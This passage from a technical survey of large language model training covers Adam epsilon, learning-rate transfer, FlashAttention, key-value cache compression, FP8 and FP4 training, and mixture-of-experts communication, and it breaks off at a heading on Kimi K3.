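The small runs also showed that the default value of ε in the Adam optimizer stops working at scale. Adam divides each update by the typical size of the gradient plus ε, a small constant usually set to 10^−8. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and in the largest models they came close to 10^−8. When the gradient is about as small as ε, adding ε roughly halves the update. Lowering ε to 10^−15 improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model, while raising it to 10^−6 made training diverge.

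The method covers only failures in which the loss worsens slowly. Wortsman and colleagues did not study the sudden spikes that the OPT and GLM teams describe. A learning rate of 0.1 is also about 800 times the rate Meta started from with OPT-175B, so the small models may develop the same failure for a different reason. The best evidence that small and large models have the same problem is that the fixes developers had found in large runs also worked in the small ones.

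Other effects may not appear in small models at all. BigScience chose BLOOM's normalization and activation functions by comparing models with 1.3 billion parameters. Later research found that a few features with extreme values emerge in models above 6.7 billion parameters, and the BLOOM team acknowledged that its comparisons might therefore not fully apply to larger models.

### Tuning a run that happens once

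A developer can train a small model seven times to find its best learning rate. Seven runs of OPT-175B would have each taken about two months on a thousand GPUs, so teams had to guess the rate from smaller models. But the best learning rate changes with model size, so a rate that works well for a small model may make a large one diverge.

The reason lies in how Adam's updates add up. Take a matrix W with n inputs. Its starting weights are random, with both signs, so their contributions to an output partly cancel, and initialization can give the output the same size at any width. Adam's updates do not cancel in this way. For a single example, the gradient for the weight from input x_j to output i is δ_i × x_j, where δ_i is the gradient at that output. Adam's first update is roughly the learning rate η times the opposite sign, so the output changes by

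−η × sign(δ_i) × Σ_j |x_j|

All n terms in the sum are positive, so doubling the width doubles the change. A learning rate that worked at width 256 has 16 times the effect at width 4,096.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used this analysis to design maximal update parametrization, or muP. For matrices whose number of inputs grows with the model's width, muP makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the width. The embedding keeps its learning rate, because the vocabulary size does not depend on the width. If 0.01 is best at width 256, then at width 4,096 the embedding still uses 0.01 and the hidden matrices use 0.01 / 16 = 0.000625. muP also shrinks the output layer's starting weights and adjusts the scaling of the attention logits. The best setting then stays about the same as the model gets wider, so engineers can tune a narrow model and use its settings in a wide one.

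In 2022, *Tensor Programs V* tested whether training settings tuned on a small model would work on a much larger one. The paper searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them unchanged to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, about 170 times as many. The resulting model outperformed OpenAI's published results for GPT-3 6.7B, and the search used 7% as much compute as the final pretraining run. This comparison does not show how close the transferred settings came to the best possible ones.

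muP does less than some descriptions suggest. Its theory is about width. Engineers need separate rules, or experience, for deeper models, bigger batches and longer runs. Wortsman and colleagues confirmed that muP kept the best learning rate steady as their models grew, but it neither lowered the loss nor widened the range of rates that worked, and high rates still required QK-norm. Where the best rate does not move, they note, a narrow range matters less in practice.

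The *K2-Horizon* team used a simpler rule in 2026. They tried different learning rates on small dense models of several sizes, all trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, and found that

best learning rate ∝ N^(−1/2)

where N is the number of active parameters, without the embedding and output layers. For models of a given depth, N grows roughly with the square of the width, so this rule also makes the learning rate fall in proportion to the width. Unlike muP, it lowers the rate for every part of the model.

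For mixture-of-experts models, the team also had to decide which parameters to count. They trained six-layer models of the same width with between 4 and 128 experts, two of them active per token. The best learning rates were between 0.003 and 0.01, with no clear trend. A dense model and the one with 128 experts both did best at 0.0075. The results were noisy, and batch sizes and run lengths varied, but the experiments gave no reason to change the learning rate just because a model stores more experts.

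The table compares the K2-Horizon models with the dense models of 2022. If the rule holds exactly, the last column is constant.

| Model | Active parameters N (billions) | Peak learning rate (× 10^−4) | Learning rate × √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| K2-Horizon 36B (MoE) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 6.9 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| K2-Horizon 375B (MoE) | 23.6 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
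| K2-Horizon 32B | 32.2 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| GLM-130B | 130 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| OPT-175B | 175 | 1.2 | 15.9 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 0.6 | 8.0 |

The K2-Horizon team used the rule to choose its learning rates, so those rows don't test it. The BLOOM and GLM-130B teams chose rates close to the rule's by other methods. That may be partly luck, since their batches were much smaller than K2-Horizon's and the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM used less than half the rate the rule would give. Meta lowered the learning rate step by step as its OPT models grew, down to 0.8 × 10^−4 at 66 billion parameters, but then set the rate for OPT-175B at 1.2 × 10^−4, about twice what the rule gives. Engineers had to keep lowering the rate by hand during that run.

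## Moving fewer bytes: attention variants and shorter number formats, 2019–2026

A training run that is stable and fits in memory can still leave its chips waiting for data, and this problem has grown. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared server hardware over 20 years. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold.

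### Why bandwidth fell behind

Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units on a chip, but data from off-chip memory has to come in through wires at the chip's edge, which are much harder to add. Designers of AI chips also favored peak speed, often leaving out layers of on-chip memory to make room for more arithmetic units. Shorter number formats increased arithmetic capability too, and Gholami and colleagues credit FP16 with a more than tenfold increase. The newest fast memory, HBM4, doubles the width of its connection to 2,048 bits, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still predicts that future gains will come more from moving less data than from adding arithmetic. Reading a number from off-chip memory also takes roughly 100 times as much energy as reading it from on-chip memory.

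Whether a calculation has to wait for memory depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it performs for each byte it loads. Nvidia's leading GPU of 2020, the A100, can do 312 trillion FLOPs per second in a 16-bit format and read at most 2 TB per second from its main memory. A calculation must therefore perform about 156 FLOPs per byte to keep the GPU busy.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOPs and moves at least 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes in BF16. That is n/3 FLOPs per byte, or about 1,365 when n is 4,096, so memory bandwidth doesn't limit the speed. Multiplying one such matrix by a single vector takes 2n² FLOPs and loads 2n² bytes, which is 1 FLOP per byte. An A100, which reads memory at 2 TB per second, would do this at less than 1% of its peak speed. Softmax and normalization also do little arithmetic per byte.

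### FlashAttention

The usual way of computing attention wastes memory bandwidth. For a text of N tokens, each attention head multiplies its queries by its keys, writes the N × N table of scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values. In GPT-2, with 1,024 tokens and heads of length 64, each head's table of scores is 16 times as large as its table of queries.

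*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) never writes the full table of attention scores to main memory. Each of the A100's 108 processors has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast as main memory. FlashAttention loads a block of queries, a block of keys and a block of values, computes that tile of the table on the chip, adds its contribution to the output, and discards the tile.

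The softmax makes this awkward, because it divides every score's exponential by the sum over the whole row, and a tile holds only part of the row. The solution is to keep a running sum. If ℓ₁ is the sum of exponentials in the first tile and o₁ the output computed from that tile alone, and ℓ₂ and o₂ are the same for the second tile, the correct output for both is

o = (ℓ₁ × o₁ + ℓ₂ × o₂) / (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)

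With ℓ₁ = 3, o₁ = 2, ℓ₂ = 1 and o₂ = 6, the output is 3. The program also tracks the largest score so far and subtracts it from the scores before taking exponentials, to prevent overflow. Apart from rounding, the result matches that of ordinary attention.

The backward pass normally needs the stored table, but FlashAttention recomputes it tile by tile from the queries and keys. Recomputing activations usually saves memory but takes more time. Here it saves both, because recomputing the table is faster than reading it from main memory. The extra memory grows in proportion to N instead of N².

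Dao and colleagues measured memory traffic as the number of reads and writes to main memory. For a head of length d and on-chip memory of size M, these grow as

standard attention: N × d + N²

FlashAttention: N² × d² / M

With d = 64 and M around 100,000, d²/M is about 0.04. The formulas leave out constant factors, and the measured saving was smaller. For one forward and backward pass of attention in a medium-sized GPT-2, traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although FLOPs rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory.

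Attention alone ran up to 7.6 times as fast in GPT-2. Training the whole model was about 3 times as fast as with baseline implementations, because the other parts took as long as before. Training BERT-large, a model that reads texts of 512 tokens, was only 15% faster, but that comparison was with the fastest entry in an industry speed contest.

Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Their methods cut FLOPs, but many were no faster in practice because they did not account for the time spent moving data. FlashAttention computes attention exactly and was faster than all of these methods on texts of up to 512 tokens, though some approximations were faster above about 1,000. It also made training on longer texts practical, and Dao and colleagues used this to lower GPT-2's perplexity by 0.7.

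FlashAttention and its successor, FlashAttention-2, have since become widely used. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports a typical speedup of two to three times over standard code. Researchers have also examined FlashAttention for the rounding errors that can make a training run diverge, as in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025).

### The key-value cache

FlashAttention reduces the data a chip moves while processing a whole text at once. Generating text poses a different problem because the model writes one token at a time, and each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. Recomputing their keys and values each time would be wasteful, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and adds one entry per layer for each new token.

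The cache for one token takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × head length × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads of length 128, and in BF16 each number takes 2 bytes. The product is 516,096 bytes, or 516 KB per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 66 GB, most of an 80 GB GPU, before counting any of the model's parameters.

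The model has to read this cache for every token it writes. At 2 TB per second, reading 66 GB takes 33 milliseconds, which alone would limit that conversation to about 30 tokens per second on one such memory. Engineers can process many conversations together so that one read of the parameters serves them all, but each conversation has its own cache.

Gholami and colleagues demonstrated the effect by running GPT-2 and BERT on a CPU. The models were similar in size and needed similar numbers of FLOPs, but GPT-2 was much slower because it processed one token at a time, mostly multiplying matrices by vectors, while BERT read the whole text at once. The experiment ran small, old models on one text at a time, so it exaggerates the problem for a busy server.

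### Shrinking each entry

The original Transformer gave every attention head its own keys and values. In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries. This makes the key-value cache much smaller, but every head has to compare its queries with the same keys. Grouped-query attention (2023) is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B uses it with 128 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so its cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be if every head had its own keys and values.

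The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024. A learned matrix compresses each token's vector into a short latent vector c, and every head obtains its own key and value from c through further matrices:

c = W_down × x

key for head i = K_i × c

value for head i = V_i × c

The cache holds only c and a short extra key that carries the token's position. In DeepSeek-V3, c has 512 elements and the extra key has 64, so each layer stores 576 numbers per token, however many heads there are. The table applies all four designs to a model with DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and 128 heads of length 128, in BF16:

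| Design | Numbers stored per layer for each token | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 32,768 | 3,998 KB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 KB |
| Latent attention | 576 | 70 KB |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 31 KB |

Latent attention needs more than twice as much memory as multi-query attention, but it still gives each head different keys and values. Producing them from c takes some extra arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the actual model's 70 KB with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention.

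### Fewer entries: DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1-Flash

Even with smaller entries, the cache grows with every token, so a million tokens at 70 KB each take 70 GB. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reduced the number of entries by using two kinds of attention in alternate layers.

Compressed sparse attention uses learned weights to merge neighboring entries into one for every four tokens. A lightweight version of attention called the indexer then scores the merged entries, and in V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, the main attention uses only the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, compressed sparse attention stores 250,000 entries per layer, and heavily compressed attention stores about 7,800. Both also keep the 128 most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most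 for predicting the next one.

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters against V3.2's 37 billion, but at a million tokens it needs only 27% of V3.2's FLOPs per generated token and 10% of its cache. DeepSeek puts the cache at about 2% of what grouped-query attention with eight groups would need in BF16. The formula above gives 250 GB for that baseline with V4-Pro's 61 layers, so V4-Pro needs about 5 GB. Part of the saving comes from keeping most of V4's cache in FP8.

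DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, goes further by sharing the cache between layers (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Only four of its 40 layers store their own long-range entries. The first two layers look only at recent tokens, and the rest reuse the stored entries. Three of the four storing layers keep one entry for every two tokens and the other keeps one for every token, so the model stores 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers in a 4-bit format, which take 288 bytes with their scaling factors, and a 68-byte key for the indexer, for a total of 356 bytes. The cache therefore takes 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

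| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | about 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

The first two rows assume BF16, and the last two leave out the recent tokens, whose share does not grow with the text.

It is hard to tell how much this compression reduces quality. On LongBench-V2, a test of reading long documents, the base version of V4-Flash scored 44.7 and that of V3.2 scored 40.2, although V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters. But DeepSeek had also collected more long documents for V4's training data, so we cannot separate the effect of the compression from that of the new data. Still, the higher score makes it unlikely that the compression did serious harm.

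### What the cache has to do with training

The key-value cache limits generation but not ordinary training, in which the model has the whole text from the start and computes every token's keys and values together. A smaller cache therefore does not by itself make pretraining faster.

Compressed sparse attention reduces arithmetic in the training pass only for long texts. DeepSeek began V4's pretraining with dense attention on texts of about 4,000 tokens. A text of that length has only about 1,000 merged entries, so choosing the best 1,024 would save nothing. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention when the texts reached 64,000 tokens, and later lengthened the texts to a million tokens. V4.1-Flash used sparse attention at 64,000 tokens from the start.

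The cache matters for training because developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The cluster therefore has to generate huge amounts of text before it can compute any gradients. Zhao and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck in this kind of training.

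V4.1-Flash's training shows how the two are connected. The answers generated during training include long records of a model using software tools, with contexts of up to a million tokens. The same accelerators switch between generating answers and training on them. When enough answers are ready, the system interrupts the unfinished ones and saves their caches so that the updated model can continue without rereading the text. At V3's 70 KB per token, saving a single million-token answer would take 70 GB, about 80 times as much as V4.1-Flash needs. Because an older version of the model wrote part of each interrupted answer, DeepSeek limits the proportion of such answers and ignores the oldest tokens when it calculates the loss.

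### FP8 training in DeepSeek-V3

A shorter number format reduces memory traffic for every matrix multiplication, not just those in attention, and also makes the arithmetic faster. BF16 was standard for large runs by 2022. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, was the first large open model trained using FP8.

FP8 has too few bits to simply replace BF16. The version DeepSeek chose has 4 bits for the exponent and 3 for the fraction, so neighboring numbers near 1 are 0.125 apart, compared with 0.008 in BF16. Its largest value is 448 and its smallest above zero is about 0.002, so software has to scale the values to make the largest one fit. If one outlier is 100,000 times as large as a typical value, scaling the outlier to 448 shrinks the typical values to 0.0045, where hardly any precision is left.

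DeepSeek limited the damage from outliers by using many scaling factors. Each token's activations get one factor for every 128 elements, and the parameters get one for every block of 128 × 128. An outlier then affects only the values that share its factor. Training became unstable when the engineers scaled activations in the same large blocks as parameters.

The H800, the GPU that DeepSeek used, also introduced errors because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up FP8 products. In a test with random matrices of width 4,096, the largest error was nearly 2%. The engineers had the chip move the total into FP32 after every 128 products, which fixed most of the error with little loss of speed.

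Many parts of the model stayed in longer formats:

- The embedding, output layer, expert router, normalization and attention calculations used BF16 or FP32.
- The master copy of the parameters and the gradients stayed in FP32.
- Adam's two running averages used BF16 instead of the usual FP32, which saved 4 bytes per parameter.

To compare FP8 with BF16, DeepSeek trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens each. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, a gap that DeepSeek considers no larger than ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of V3 itself, which was almost three times as large as the bigger test model and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The evidence that FP8 worked at full size is that the run finished and produced a strong model.

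In theory, FP8 doubles the speed of matrix multiplication compared with BF16. It also halves the memory for the activations it covers and for the working copy of the parameters, but not for the FP32 copies. V3 sent tokens to their experts in FP8 and returned the results in BF16, so each element took 3 bytes per round trip instead of 4. Zhao and colleagues also tested a format that stores the logarithm of each number. With 10 bits, it was about as accurate as BF16 for the results the experts send back, but they did not use it because converting the numbers added 50–100% overhead to the transfer.

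### FP4 in later models

By 2026 DeepSeek was using 4-bit numbers (FP4) in parts of its models. FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so it relies even more on giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. V4 uses FP4 for the parameters of the experts, which make up most of the model and take up most of its memory.

DeepSeek pretrained V4 first and introduced FP4 in post-training, using a method called quantization-aware training:

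1. The optimizer keeps the master parameters in FP32.
2. Before each forward pass, the program rounds the expert parameters to FP4 and converts the result to FP8. This second conversion loses nothing, and the existing FP8 software can do the arithmetic.
3. The backward pass computes gradients for the rounded parameters and applies them to the FP32 master copy as if no rounding had happened.

The model learns parameters that still work after rounding. When it generates answers for reinforcement learning, it uses the FP4 parameters directly. The chip therefore reads half as many bytes for the experts as it would in FP8, and the model behaves as it will for users.

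FP4 saves memory and bandwidth here, but it didn't speed up arithmetic on the hardware DeepSeek had, where multiplying FP4 by FP8 numbers was no faster than multiplying two FP8 numbers. Future chips could in theory do it about a third more efficiently. The indexer in V4's compressed sparse attention does run faster, because it uses FP4 for both queries and keys. DeepSeek also shortened the indexer's scores from FP32 to BF16, which doubled the speed of picking the best entries while still finding 99.7% of the right ones.

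DeepSeek extended FP4 to the main key-value cache in V4.1-Flash, again through quantization-aware training after pretraining, and found only a marginal loss of quality. The cache for the most recent tokens stayed in FP8 because it was more sensitive to rounding. Other researchers are testing FP4 for pretraining itself, where rounding errors can build up over a much longer run.

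## Mixture of experts at hundreds of billions of parameters and beyond, 2024–2026

DeepSeek used FP8 arithmetic and a compressed cache to deal with slow memory, but V3's experts created a separate communication problem. V3 stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. In most layers, the router sends each token to eight experts, usually on other chips. DeepSeek's GPUs were unusually slow at exchanging data, so much of V3's design aims to move tokens efficiently. The same problem has since arisen with larger models on faster chips.

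### Small experts and shared experts

DeepSeek had settled the design of these layers at the start of 2024, when *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposed making experts smaller and more numerous and letting each token use more of them. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two. If every expert is split into four narrower ones, the router picks eight of 256. The layer has about as many parameters and does about as much arithmetic as before, but the number of possible selections rises from 2,016 to about 410 trillion. The router can therefore fit the mixture more closely to each token. The count overstates the benefit, though. DeepSeek-V3 picks eight of 256 experts in each of these layers, but it was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so no layer can have used more than 4% of the possible selections.

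The other change was to add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Some transformations are useful for almost any token, and without shared experts, many routed experts would each have to learn them. Shared experts tend to learn these transformations because they get a gradient from every token, though nothing in the code assigns them this work. They also help keep chips busy, since Nvidia's training software, described in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), can run them while the routed tokens are in transit.

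DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter test model performed about as well as the dense model Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation, but stored more than twice as many parameters.

Small experts increase traffic. In the example above, each token's vector now goes to eight experts instead of two, and each expert does a quarter as much arithmetic for each vector it receives. An expert in V3 has 44 million parameters, compared with 537 million in Google's 2021 model GLaM.

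Experts can also be split too finely. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. The team chose somewhat coarser experts, in line with earlier findings that these can be more efficient and more stable when the load is uneven. The next model, described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), also has 33 billion active parameters, but it has 256 routed experts instead of 192, which raises the total to 688 billion parameters.

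### Balancing the load without a penalty

Google's models kept the load even across experts by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty's strength is hard to set. If it is too weak, a few experts get most of the tokens, and if it is too strong, its gradient pulls the router away from the choices that predict text best.

DeepSeek-V3 balances the load mainly with a number b_i for each expert, called a bias, which no gradient touches. The router gives expert i a score s_i between 0 and 1, and then:

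pick the 8 experts with the highest s_i + b_i

weight of a chosen expert = s_i / (sum of s over the chosen experts)

After each training step, the software lowers expert i's bias, b_i, by a fixed amount γ if the expert received more than its share of the batch, and raises it by γ if it received less. Suppose experts A and B compete for the last place with scores of 0.60 and 0.59, and A is overloaded. Once A's bias has fallen to −0.02 and B's has risen to 0.01, their adjusted scores are 0.58 and 0.60, so the token goes to B. The weight of B's output still depends on its original score of 0.59, because the bias affects only which experts receive the token.

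DeepSeek's *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) compared the two methods on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The bias gave both a better model and a more even load. These tests were small, but V3's load also stayed even enough throughout training that the model dropped no tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek still kept a very weak penalty for imbalance within a single text, because the bias responds only to totals over the whole batch.

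### Slow links between servers

Nvidia built the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Its links to other GPUs in the same server ran at less than half the speed of the H100's. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, eight to a server, and reported usable bandwidth of 160 GB/s inside a server and 50 GB/s between servers.

Each layer's 256 routed experts sat on 64 GPUs in eight servers. If a token's eight experts were spread at random, an average of seven would be on other servers, and the token's vector would cross the slow network seven times. V3's router limits this traffic by choosing servers first. It adds the two highest expert scores on each server, keeps the four servers with the highest sums, and picks the eight experts from those. The vector crosses the network at most once for each chosen server. One GPU there receives it and forwards it over the faster internal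 links to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.

The links within a node are 3.2 times as fast as the links between nodes, so each vector that arrives at a node can go on to an average of 3.2 experts there without causing a delay. DeepSeek calculated that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead.

Even with this limit, communication took about as long as computation. A GPU that waited for each transfer would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek's answer was a form of pipeline parallelism called DualPipe:

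1. The software feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, so each GPU always has one in its forward pass and another in its backward pass.
2. It splits the work on each into attention, sending tokens out, expert arithmetic, and bringing results back.
3. It schedules the pieces so that one micro-batch's tokens are in transit while the GPU computes on the other.

DualPipe needs two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek had enough memory for this because it had already divided the experts among 64 GPUs. DualPipe also reserves 20 of each GPU's 132 processors for moving data, so about 15% of them do no model arithmetic.

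V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, 2.664 million of them for pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and test runs. Pretraining 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, so each GPU averaged about 340 TFLOP/s. That is about 35% of the H800's peak in BF16 but only 17% of its peak in FP8, the format V3 used for most of its arithmetic. V3's utilization was therefore higher than Beam's 21% when measured against the BF16 peak, but lower when measured against the FP8 peak.

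### From sharding to expert parallelism at 535 billion parameters

V3 used expert parallelism from the start. Wojdyla's team at Open Athena adopted it in 2026 to train models larger than the 360 billion parameters that FSDP could fit in one rack. Each rack had 64 accelerators in use, with 11.6 TiB of combined memory.

The obstacle to a larger model was that FSDP gathers whole layers, and about 97% of the parameters in the 360-billion-parameter model belonged to routed experts. Total memory was sufficient, since the 535-billion-parameter model's almost 8 TiB of training state would have left about 60 GiB free on each accelerator.

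Whether moving the tokens instead of the experts also reduces traffic depends on the batch. Let a layer have N experts, of which each token uses K, and let each expert consist of three matrices of size h × d, where h is the length of the vectors it receives and d is its inner width. In the forward pass, each accelerator moves roughly

FSDP: 3 × N × h × d numbers

expert parallelism: 2 × t × K × h numbers

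where t is the number of tokens it processes, and the 2 covers the way there and back. Expert parallelism moves less if t is below 3Nd / 2K.

The 535-billion-parameter model has 384 routed experts and uses eight per token, so expert parallelism moves less data as long as each accelerator handles fewer than 72 × d tokens, where d is the width of an expert. Wojdyla's example batch has 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens per rack, or 65,536 tokens per accelerator, so the experts must be more than about 910 wide. Comparable models have experts 2,000 to 3,000 wide, which would cut the data moved by a factor of two to three. The saving shrinks as batches get larger.

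Switching to expert parallelism for the routed experts let the team train a model about 50% larger with the same 23 billion active parameters, at 21.5% utilization.

Their software gives each expert a fixed capacity, as Google's did, and it dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. A token that loses one assignment still has seven other experts and the two shared ones. If the drops were random, about a quarter of tokens would lose at least one expert in each layer. Wojdyla describes the choice of software as a trade-off between drop rate, throughput and model size. Zoph and colleagues' experiments with expert capacity suggest that dropping assignments does modest harm.

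### LatentMoE

The traffic to and from the experts is proportional to K × h, where K is the number of experts per token and h is the length of the vector that each expert receives. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) concluded that reducing h would do the least harm, because using fewer or narrower experts cuts the number of nonlinear units that process each token, which theory links to quality.

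A LatentMoE layer compresses each token's vector before sending it out and expands the combined result when it comes back:

y = W_up × Σ p_i E_i(W_down × x) + shared experts(x)

W_down is a learned matrix that turns a vector of length h into a latent vector of length ℓ, and W_up turns the latent vector back into one of length h. The router and the shared experts still use the full vector because they add little to the traffic.

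Open Athena's model compresses vectors from 6,144 numbers to 3,072, which halves the traffic. For the example batch, each accelerator sends out 3.2 GB of token vectors per layer instead of 6.4 GB. At 900 GB/s, sending them takes 3.6 milliseconds instead of 7.2. Over the 50 GB/s links between racks, even the compressed vectors would take 64 milliseconds.

Compression also makes each expert smaller, because one side of its matrices now has length ℓ instead of h. Developers can keep the savings or use them to add experts. If they halve the vector's length and double both the number of experts and the number each token uses, the traffic, arithmetic and stored parameters of the routed experts stay about the same, and the router has many more combinations to choose from. Elango and colleagues recommend adding experts. In their tests, on models of up to 95 billion parameters, LatentMoE was more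 accurate for the same amount of arithmetic and number of parameters.

Nvidia used a latent mixture-of-experts design in its models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares a standard layer with a latent one. The standard layer has 128 experts, of which six are active, and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The latent layer has 512 experts, of which 22 are active, and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. The latent layer sends 22,528 numbers per token in each direction, compared with 24,576 for the standard layer.

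NVIDIA's *Think Smart About Sparse Compute* estimates the arithmetic for the two extra matrices at about 9% of the total for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot. The same analysis projects that LatentMoE could run up to 3.5 times as fast as a standard model of equal accuracy, but this calculation is about serving users and comes from the company that proposed the design. It is also unclear how far to compress the vector, which can't carry the information the experts need if it is too short. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that Elango and colleagues chose their fourfold compression by experiment and gave no general rule for setting the latent length and the experts' width together.

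### When computation can hide communication

Overlapping communication with computation works only if the transfers finish before the computation does. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a simple condition for this. For one token going to one expert, h and d have the same meanings as before.

The expert multiplies the vector by three matrices, and each multiplication takes 2 × h × d FLOPs, so the arithmetic is 6hd FLOPs. As in V3, each number takes 3 bytes for the round trip, so the traffic is 3h bytes. If C is the accelerator's speed in FLOP/s and B its interconnect bandwidth in bytes per second, the transfer takes no longer than the arithmetic when

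3h / B ≤ 6hd / C

which simplifies to

C / B ≤ 2d

V4-Pro's experts have an inner width of 3,072, so communication can fully overlap with computation only if the ratio of compute to bandwidth (C/B) is at most 6,144 FLOPs per byte. At that limit, each GB/s of bandwidth supports about 6.1 TFLOP/s of compute.

A 900 GB/s link within a rack therefore supports up to 5.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and a 50 GB/s link between racks supports up to 0.31 × 10^15. Nvidia's GB200 peaks at about 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP4, by Elango and colleagues' figures, and at roughly half that in FP8 and a quarter in BF16. The limit set by each link changes slightly with the number format because the format affects the size of the outgoing vectors.

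| Format of arithmetic and outgoing vectors | Peak speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Largest C/B that hides communication | C/B within a rack | C/B between racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 | 4,608 | 2,778 | 50,000 |
| FP8 | 5 | 6,144 | 5,556 | 100,000 |
| FP4 | 10 | 7,373 | 11,111 | 200,000 |

Within a rack, the GB200 meets the condition in BF16, only just meets it in FP8, and misses it in FP4. Between racks, it falls short by a factor of 11 to 27. This is a strong reason to keep all the experts of a layer inside one rack, which is why rack size matters so much to developers of these models.

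Chips never reach their peak speed, so the real requirement is looser. V3's experts are 2,048 wide, which gives a limit of 4,096 FLOPs per byte, or 205 TFLOP/s over 50 GB/s links. Sending at most four copies of a vector for eight experts doubles this to 410 TFLOP/s. V3's GPUs averaged about 340 TFLOP/s, below this limit, and could also compute attention and the shared expert during the transfers. An H800 running near its peak would have spent much of its time waiting for data.

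The vector's length h cancels out of the condition. LatentMoE shrinks the routed experts' traffic and arithmetic in proportion, so it does not make the two easier to overlap. It helps because the traffic falls while the arithmetic outside the routed experts stays the same. Wider experts relax the condition, which is one advantage of V4-Pro's 3,072 over V3's 2,048. Elango and colleagues used a calculation with the same structure to estimate that a GB200 would spend about nine times as long on communication as on computation for experts 1,536 wide. They counted only one of the three matrix multiplications, and counting all three gives a ratio of about 3.

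The condition also assumes that the chip can start computing before all its tokens have arrived. DeepSeek wrote software for V4 that divides a layer's experts into small groups, called waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives tokens for the next and sends back results from the previous one. With this software, V4 ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use as with software that ran the steps separately, and up to 1.96 times as fast when generating answers for reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built similar software for training. Cursor's *Mixture-of-Kittens* reports that this software raised throughput by a factor of 1.41 across several racks.

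In V4, DeepSeek replaced the limit on how many servers a token can go to with a new way of dividing the work among chips. It also replaced the dense feed-forward blocks in the first few layers with mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers that have no learned router. In these layers, a fixed formula assigns experts according to which word or word piece the token represents.

DeepSeek concluded that chip designers should provide just enough bandwidth to hide the communication. Beyond that balance point, faster links gain little, and the chip area would be better used for something else.

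### Kimi K3's 896 experts

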